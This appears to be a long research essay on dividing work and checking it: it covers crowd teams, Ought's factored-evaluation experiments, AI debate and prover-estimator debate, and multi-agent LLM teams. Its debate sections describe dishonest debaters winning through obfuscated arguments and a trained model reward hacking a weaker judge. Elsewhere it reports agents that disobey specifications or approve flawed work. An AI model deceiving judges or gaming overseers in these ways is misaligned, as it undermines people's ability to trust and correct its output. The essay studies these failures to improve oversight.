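*Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014) describes teams of skilled freelancers who follow a planned sequence of tasks, each passing work to the next. These teams completed design prototypes, courses and film animations in half the work time of teams that managed themselves. A fixed division of work can therefore do very well on skilled jobs when someone knows the steps in advance. On longer projects, however, the best way to divide the work can change during the project.

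The method failed on more open-ended projects. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilot teams kept failing because nobody could completely divide the goal before starting. The researchers replaced the fixed sequence with a hierarchy of roles. Anyone in it could propose a new task, a new role or a different structure, and a person one level up reviewed each proposal.

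Three outsiders then each led a project for six weeks. One made an app that lets ambulance crews send reports ahead to a hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning business workshops. They hired 93 freelancers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The teams made 566 changes to their plans, nearly one for every task. The leaders proposed 9 percent of the changes, while team leads proposed 68 percent and other workers 22 percent.

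Many of the changes responded to things nobody had known at the start. User tests showed that the ambulance app needed a redesign to handle the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The leader also realized that the app might have to comply with federal rules on medical privacy. He couldn't find a freelancer who knew the rules, so he hired a security engineer in Egypt to learn them.

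The card game shows how a problem can appear only when the pieces come together. Its leaders hired 12 poets to write short verses for the cards. This was a sensible way to get variety, and *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which draws on 107 papers, lists such redundancy as a way to encourage diverse answers. A reviewer who checked the poems one at a time could have approved them all, but after reading them together, the leaders decided they wanted a more consistent tone and hired another poet to create a unified set.

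All three leaders were satisfied, and independent experts judged each result to be at least average for its kind. Valentine and colleagues had no comparison group and claimed only that crowds organized this way can do complex work. The workshop project had to be scaled back when it risked going over budget and missing its deadline, and some workers wished the leaders had planned more carefully.

These organizations are good evidence that hierarchy can work, but weak evidence that work can be split into 15-minute tasks. The freelancers worked an average of 35 hours each, and half of the tasks took more than three hours. They could also message each other and see what other teams were doing. When fixing small bugs, they stopped updating the official task list and sorted out the work among themselves as they went.

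In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine, from the same group, looked more closely at fixed plans by studying 22 workers in six teams developing websites. The plans helped the workers coordinate but often stopped them from adapting when circumstances changed. For example, a programmer might discover, after the designer has finished and left, that a page design won't work. The programmer can then build the bad page or wait for someone to reopen the earlier step.

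A question tree is more flexible than a fixed sequence, but its workers still can't change the question they received or anything in another branch. If the programmer and designer were in different branches, the problem would have to reach the first person above both of them, who would need to recognize it in a short report and send a new question down. People who have 15 minutes each could manage one such correction, but a project that needs 566 of them would put a heavy load on them.

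### A faster wheel

People can sometimes improve a design without understanding it or planning how to divide the work. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person.

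The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would win. Placing weights near the hub speeds up a wheel by making it easier to spin, and arranging them unevenly can speed it up by giving it an extra push at the start. Participants tended to notice only one of these effects. When they could also pass on written theories, the wheels didn't improve any faster, and the theories narrowed what the next person tried.

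Immediate feedback can explain much of this success. Suppose the speeds of random settings are spread evenly between the slowest and fastest possible. If five people who know nothing about wheels try five random settings each and keep the fastest of the 25, they will on average get 96 percent of the way from the slowest speed to the fastest. If they can't time the wheel and keep a setting at random, they will on average get 50 percent of the way.

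The relay players had much less feedback. They could learn from Project Euler that an answer was wrong, but not whether the latest change had brought the program closer to a right one. They were like the burglar in Simon's example whose safe doesn't click. Small tests, such as the four-day answer for Prize Strings, gave them feedback similar to the clicks.

A city can't build 25 tram lines and keep the best one, so a chain of transit planners would need some other way to tell whether a change was an improvement. A computer model of passenger traffic could score each change quickly, but the planners would then be working to raise the plan's score, even where the model is wrong. Even when the feedback is accurate, as it was for the wheel, the last person in the chain may have an excellent design and still be unable to judge the next one without testing it.

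## Experiments in which people checked answers in pieces

When nobody can test a design, reviewers have to judge it by reasoning, and that work may be easier to divide than the design work was. Designers split a task before they know how the pieces will affect each other, while a reviewer can see many of those effects in the finished plan. A reviewer also doesn't have to check every part if someone who knows the plan well is trying to expose its faults.

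Suppose one expert says the tram is the more useful transit design and gives three supporting claims. A rival who disagrees must reject one of the claims or deny that together they support the answer. A judge can follow that one dispute down to the next level and ignore everything else. In the tree with four levels below the top, answering the question took 121 workers, but settling the dispute takes five judges, one on each level.

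Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a system that submits a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

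In the ideal case, the judge saves an enormous amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation in which each step combines two earlier yes-or-no answers into a new one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the location of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, that takes at most about

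log₂ *s* + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no answer. For a million steps, it is about 23. The proof assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so an honest critic always finds an error if there is one. Human critics often don't.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

In 2019 Ought had people play a game much like this. A judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review, never all of it. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from.

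The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which both experts answered and a different judge, with the same reading limit, decided which answer was honest. That judge could ask questions too. A branch ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had expected players to discover good questions by trying to win, but many of their strategies depended on the rules of the game or the peculiarities of album reviews. Ought's staff also found it hard to invent strategies, and concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to work on the problem full time.

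One suggestion was for the judge to begin by asking both experts for a procedure for choosing between their answers. That could help a judge who didn't know where to start. But the malicious expert would also propose a procedure, so the judge would still have to tell a good one from a bad one.

The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and nobody chose an answer to the main question. The tree could have grown much larger, since three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions if every judge used all six questions.

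Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest. This brings the work back down to one judge per level. It also makes the result depend on the honest expert knowing which branch contains the lie.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports Ought's next experiment, which replaced the live game with complete arguments that experts wrote in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then built a tree of supporting evidence, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

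Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and was told to assume all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review or the other steps. If the judges of any step thought it probably failed, the claim was rejected.

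Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 trees in which at least four people had judged every step. The depth-2 trees had about four steps each. To turn several people's estimates into one verdict on a step, Ought chose how skeptical a judge to follow and how high that judge's estimate had to be. For depth 2, it followed nearly the most skeptical judge of each step and required an estimate above 23 percent. These were the results:

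| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so the judges at depth 0 were essentially guessing. The judges at depths 1 and 2 did better and rarely accepted a false claim, the mistake Ought most wanted to avoid. But they also rejected more than half of the true claims.

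Even this modest success is uncertain, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. Accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.55 when the settings were changed to follow the median judge with a 75 percent threshold. The results also did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1. Depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, but took more than four times as many judgments.

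If anything, the design favored depth 2. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, with instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The claim seemed supported because its subclaims were that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread.

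The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because experts could rebut only with direct quotations, which can't show that something is missing. This is partly a flaw in the rules, and Ought proposed letting experts rebut with their own claims but did not test the change. Even then, a judge would have to decide whether the gap mattered, which is harder than confirming that a quotation supports a sentence.

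In other cases, the evidence against a claim was spread across the whole review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. But the reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and various remarks made this clear, including that one of them had graduated from college. A review can run to 5,000 characters, and Ought found it hard to condense those remarks into a 200-character quotation. True claims failed for the same reason, since a reviewer can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word.

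The judges also disagreed widely about the same step after reading the same few lines. Most tended to believe the claims, and the average estimate was usually above 50 percent even for false ones, which explains why following the most skeptical judge worked best. This also suggests that the steps were still too complicated. Ought had wanted each one to be easy, but many required judges to weigh a rebuttal against the evidence or notice a small difference in wording.

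Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In a comment, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked whether Ought had done the further experiments it had talked about, but nobody answered him there. The experiment is weak evidence for factored evaluation and fairly good evidence that short excerpts leave out information a judge needs, even when they come from a one-page, nontechnical review.

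### What it costs to reject an argument for one bad step

Rejecting an argument if any step fails makes sense when every step is necessary, but the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound argument grows with its length. If judges wrongly reject 10 percent of sound steps and their errors are independent, they will accept a sound five-step argument 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵) and a sound fifty-step argument about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

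The rule does keep out bad arguments. If judges catch a flawed step 70 percent of the time, a five-step argument with one flaw passes about 20 percent of the time, and a fifty-step argument with one flaw passes about 0.2 percent of the time. At both lengths, a sound argument is three times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Passing is therefore equally strong evidence that an argument is sound at either length, but almost no long arguments pass.

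For 90 percent of sound fifty-step arguments to survive, judges can wrongly reject only about 0.2 percent of sound steps. A majority vote helps a great deal if the judges' mistakes are independent. In that case, 24 percent of these arguments survive with three judges per step, and 87 percent survive with seven. But Ought's judges tended to overlook the same missing evidence, so voting would have helped them less.

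People should make fewer mistakes on simpler steps, but an argument then needs more steps. If Ought split every step in two, the error rate per step would have to fall by about half for a sound argument to remain as likely to pass. A sound argument with ten steps and a 5 percent error rate per step would pass 60 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for one with five steps and a 10 percent error rate.

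An overseer could instead score each piece and combine the scores. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mathematically for a system whose full outputs are too long for a person to judge. If people can give numerical scores to short pieces, a suitable method can learn from these scores alone, and its average shortfall from the best possible behavior shrinks toward zero. If people can only say which of two options is better, they have to compare larger plans as well as small pieces. For example, a reviewer might prefer one tunnel to another and one depot to another, but these preferences don't show whether the city should give up the better depot to get the better tunnel.

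### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems between human debaters, with human judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, but better rules could counter most of them. Some debaters shifted between two meanings of an ambiguous phrase. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. Other debaters repeatedly asked the same question so that the debate never ended, and the remedy was to deduct part of their score each time they chose where the debate went next.

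Barnes and Christiano also had a rule for arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together, like the one about the film banned in China. In every round, the debaters could also argue over which answer was better given these claims.

The researchers could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. For example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If *n* is a prime number other than 2, dividing 2^(*n* − 1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 15 is 3 times 5. More elaborate tests can do the same for numbers with hundreds of digits, whose factors may be practically impossible to find.

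Suppose a dishonest debater claims that one of these huge numbers is prime because it has no factor below some point and no factor above it. The honest debater has run the test and knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but doesn't know which. The debaters can pick one range and split it again, but the honest debater still has to guess where a factor is. After 20 splits, there are about a million possible ranges, and almost all of them contain no factor.

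To the judge, a long argument with one wrong step looks much like an honest one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, all ten will be correct 99 percent of the time, compared with every time in a sound argument. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime number example to defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every problem they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

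In this method, a debater chose a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argued from that claim, and repeated the process. The debater didn't need to know where the argument failed. Honest arguments about the same problems also became very long. One had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to settle.

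Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search properly, or if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 30 steps at random will find a mistake about 96 percent of the time. If one wrong step is enough to make the argument fail, the same check will find that step 3 percent of the time. They thought many important decisions fell outside both groups, and that the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

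Experts don't usually reach their conclusions through steps a layperson could follow. An engineer who has seen similar ground before may be right to be 90 percent sure that a tunnel will flood. To convince a judge, she has to replace that experience with a long argument she didn't use to reach her conclusion, and she may be no better than anyone else at finding the mistakes in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems. A calculation may be short in a form that an AI system can check but far too long to write out in a form that people can check.

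### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate, a set of rules under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and claims that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the end a person settles a small question. The prover gains points for being right about the direction of an error and loses them for being wrong.

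Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator says that each has a 90 percent chance of being true, but that they can't all be true. The prover objects that 90 percent is too low for one of them. If the score is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimate, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. On average that comes to

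0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains no advantage from a flaw that even it can't find, and the estimator can reject the main claim without finding the flaw.

The proof that this works has two parts with different assumptions. One part shows that a dishonest prover can't win on average, however it splits the problem, as long as the estimator can do somewhat more computation than the prover. The bound on how much more grows eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so splits have to be small.

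An honest prover can win only if it knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4.

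An argument that needs all of its claims to be true is much less stable. If it has fifty claims, each is wrong 2 percent of the time, and no two are ever wrong at once, then the conclusion is always wrong. Here ρ is 50, and the method has no real advantage over checking every claim.

When an argument isn't stable, the method rejects it even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it could happen often. For example, "The tram line is safe" depends on the tunnel, the brakes, the signals and everything else being safe. Each of these claims could rest on several independent tests, which would make it more stable, but someone would have to know that the tests were independent. Nobody has yet shown how many of the arguments an overseer needs are stable. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three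 researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments on debate usually let the judge read everything that both sides say, so they test whether an opponent helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. They provide little evidence about dividing the judging among several people. The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. They did better when they also saw quotations the writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments didn't help.

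The arguments on the two sides did not address each other, so the next experiment added counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges were right 74.8 percent of the time without any arguments and 72.2 percent with both arguments and counterarguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

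More recent studies, with AI debaters, have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were skeptics. Two copies of GPT-4o used sources to argue for opposite answers, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

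The single adviser helped little because it persuaded judges whether or not it was right. When it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of them ended with the right answer. An overseer who hears only from the system that proposed a plan is in the same position as those judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 507 people and technical topics that few of them knew. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser again made no real difference. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so accuracy after a debate was 7.6 percentage points above chance.

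Combining several judges helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the judges talked to each other and 62.2 percent afterward. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, whose judges don't talk to each other. Judges who said they were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, so an overseer could act only on confident judgments but would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

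Earlier experiments may help explain the difference between the null results and the gains. Carro and colleagues note that debate has helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and has had less consistent effects when everyone had the same information. When the text is hidden, much of the benefit may come from the debaters finding the relevant passage. The judge in the pykrete example benefited from reading two quotations from an article he hadn't seen.

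Studies that replace the human judge with a weak AI model show more clearly what a critic has to contribute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

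A critic can also mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. A critic largely prevented this, but only after the researchers limited its critiques to at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limits on text therefore serve a purpose Ought didn't have in mind when it introduced them, although they also keep an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

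### When people check the pieces with help

A person can also judge a critique instead of the original work, or a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing (2025)* suggests that this could get easier at each level because attention moves from details to general principles, and each critique gives the next reader a structure to start from. But a reader who works from critiques depends on them to include whatever matters, as Ought's judges depended on quotations.

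Other researchers have had an AI system divide the checking and give people only part of it. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built a model that checks AI-written sentences by splitting each one into separate factual claims, searching the web for evidence about each claim and giving a verdict. On its own, the model judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly. People working alone did worse overall, but better on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest. Giving people only those sentences, along with the evidence the model had found, raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

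The help worked best when it left out the model's opinion. Raters who saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the model too much. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them perform worse.

Legal checklists are well suited to checking in pieces because the law has already divided the question. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* examined how people review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, by checking one legal requirement at a time. People without help did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People did better with its help and caught most of its mistakes, but they also followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that people without help had judged correctly.

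Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a general version of this on several kinds of question. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Compared with people working without help, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on very hard academic questions. These figures are rough because the researchers tested only the 191 questions on which the model was least confident, from eight sets.

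The gain was zero on all three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model split these questions by the conversation's topic rather than by whether anyone was being deceptive. A person could then check every fact in a subtask correctly and still miss that the speaker had chosen those facts to mislead.

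## What AI systems show when they divide work among copies

Software can now do every job in a question tree, from splitting the task to combining the results. Shah expected copies to do this better than an office because they could share a goal, they could learn an elaborate procedure once, and duplicating them would cost little. Researchers have begun to test how large these advantages are.

Most of their experiments test whether dividing work raises performance. An overseer also needs to know whether dividing work lets someone less capable than the system judge the result. A team of copies might solve a problem that no single copy could solve, yet its result could be hard to judge because the overseer would have a thousand messages to read.

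In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries, so people could rate each step without reading the book. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic one step at a time, which raised its accuracy on the simplest problems from 15 to 66 percent. When the nesting was three levels deep, accuracy fell to 17 percent with the steps and 2 percent without them.

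### One move per agent

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so three disks take seven and 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

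Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent, a fresh copy of the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent.

For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

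*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Suppose the model gets 998 moves in 1,000 right. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a winning margin of two votes raises the chance to 1.5 percent, and requiring three raises it to 99 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three, and their system finished the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

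If one answer costs *c*, a task of *s* steps costs about

*csk* / (2*p* − 1)

In the example, that is slightly more than three answers per move, or about 3.2 million in total. The margin *k* has to grow only with the logarithm of *s*, so a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. But if each agent makes *m* moves in a row, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), because an agent rarely gets a long series of moves exactly right. With the same margin, 1,000 moves per agent would cost about seven times as much as one, and 5,000 would cost about 22,000 times as much.

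This is the best evidence so far for very fine division, but Meyerson and colleagues supplied the division themselves. They wrote the strategy into every agent's instructions and made each step one move, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The puzzle also passes all four tests of divisibility, since the position of 20 disks is everything the next agent needs to know. A short conventional program could solve it too. Their result therefore supports cheap redundancy for work that someone has already divided well, but has little bearing on whether copies can find a good division. Meyerson and colleagues began to address that question with a version in which agents also vote on how to split a problem. They tried it on multiplying long numbers and called the results promising.

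Voting also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any wrong one at every step. Where a wrong answer is more common, requiring a larger margin makes the error more likely. If, at one of the million moves, the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer otherwise, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time with a margin of three votes, and less than 2 percent with a margin of ten.

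Meyerson and colleagues looked for such shared errors. When they ran a trial of 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away answers that were badly formatted or very long, which removed some shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter answers.

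### When a team does better than one agent

Most useful work has no known strategy that an agent can follow step by step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In an independent team, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers. A centralized team had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work. In a decentralized team, agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had a lead agent and also let its workers talk to each other.

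Every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning, so a team that talked more had less left for the task. These were the average results:

| Arrangement | Financial analysis (% success) | Planning in Minecraft (% success) | All six sets (% success) | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 7.2 |
| Independent | About 55 | 17.0 | 37.0 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 60.9 | 33.2 | 47.7 | 26.1 |
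| Centralized | 63.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 60.4 | 34.6 | 45.2 | 44.3 |

In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another a company's filings, and a third its operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and often ran out of budget before it had searched widely enough.

The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent took three steps. It looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work. The team spent much of its budget discussing the task.

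On average across all six sets, the decentralized team did 1.1 percentage points better than a single agent, and the other teams did worse. Dividing the work wasn't worthwhile when each step depended on the one before, even with identical goals and cheap labor.

Kim and colleagues also used records of the agents' work to estimate how errors spread. They calculated that coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralized ones. These figures estimate how much extra work the failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63 percent of their tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4 percent. The estimated spread of errors had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

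The independent teams' poor results show that extra copies can make performance worse when nobody reconciles their work. They aren't evidence against Meyerson's method, because the teams didn't vote or compare answers.

Teams also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The evidence was weaker under stricter statistical tests, and the models were from 2025. If the pattern holds, teams will be worth using on fewer of today's tasks as models improve, though people may then give the models harder tasks.

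Teams of copies also face Brooks's problem that coordination takes more work as a team grows. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns on a task, compared with seven for one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

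In 2025 two companies that build agents gave opposite advice about using teams of agents. Anthropic's research tool used a lead agent that sent several helpers to search at the same time. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, it did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research tests, while using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Differences in token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, an effect that Kim's experiments ruled out by keeping budgets equal.

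Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In its example, two agents each build part of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its subtask and makes a Super Mario-style background, and the other makes a bird that doesn't move like the original. Even if both agents know the whole task, their work may not match, because neither can see what the other is doing. Cognition concluded that agents need each other's full history, including the steps they took. Anthropic partly agreed, advising against teams for work with many dependencies, such as most programming. The two companies were mainly describing different tasks.

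### What goes wrong inside a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, et al., 2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. System design problems made up 44.2 percent of the failures, including agents disobeying the task's specification (11.8 percent). Another 32.3 percent arose between agents, for example when one drifted from its assigned task (7.4 percent). The remaining 23.5 percent were failures of checking, such as an agent approving something wrong (9.1 percent).

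These agents had no budgets to defend or promotions to win, so divided work can fail in many ways even without office politics. Cemri and Pan compare these failures to those of human organizations, where capable people can fail together because the structure is bad. They also found that agents often checked work superficially. A chess program passed review because it compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The models were about as capable as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so newer ones probably make fewer of the simpler mistakes.

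Two 2026 studies tested ideas from organization theory more directly on agents and got conflicting results. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI*, hierarchies designed by people performed best. They were more compact than those designed by a model and divided subordinates more evenly among managers. The model-designed hierarchies did better when a critic supervised the design. But *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* reports that agents did better when they organized themselves than when they worked in a designed structure.

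*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) varied only one feature of a hierarchy, a manager's power to send work back, while keeping the roles, instructions, tools and models the same. The results suggest that this power might make the output worse. If so, a checker can do harm even when it has the same goal as the worker, perhaps by asking for changes to work that was already good.

The disagreement may come from differences in both the tasks and the grading. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* measured quality with a language model, while *Loop-Back Authority* combined five model judges with a fixed check against the specification. A model judge could score a team's work highly because of its writing style.

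Researchers have described possible structures faster than they have tested them. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws on two management theorists, combining Meredith Belbin's nine team roles with Henry Mintzberg's five ways of coordinating work. *OrgAgent* (2026), which arranges agents like a company, points out that existing theory mostly concerns people and doesn't explain how to organize models within a single task.

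Shah's argument about practice is harder to assess from this work, because Kim and colleagues deliberately gave every team the same instructions and didn't tune them for particular models. A team that had practiced a good procedure might do better than any they tested.

### What copies fail to pass on

Copies of one model with one goal have no reason to mislead each other, and they use words the same way. If honest reports between them lose little information, a chain of copies should learn almost as well as a single agent.

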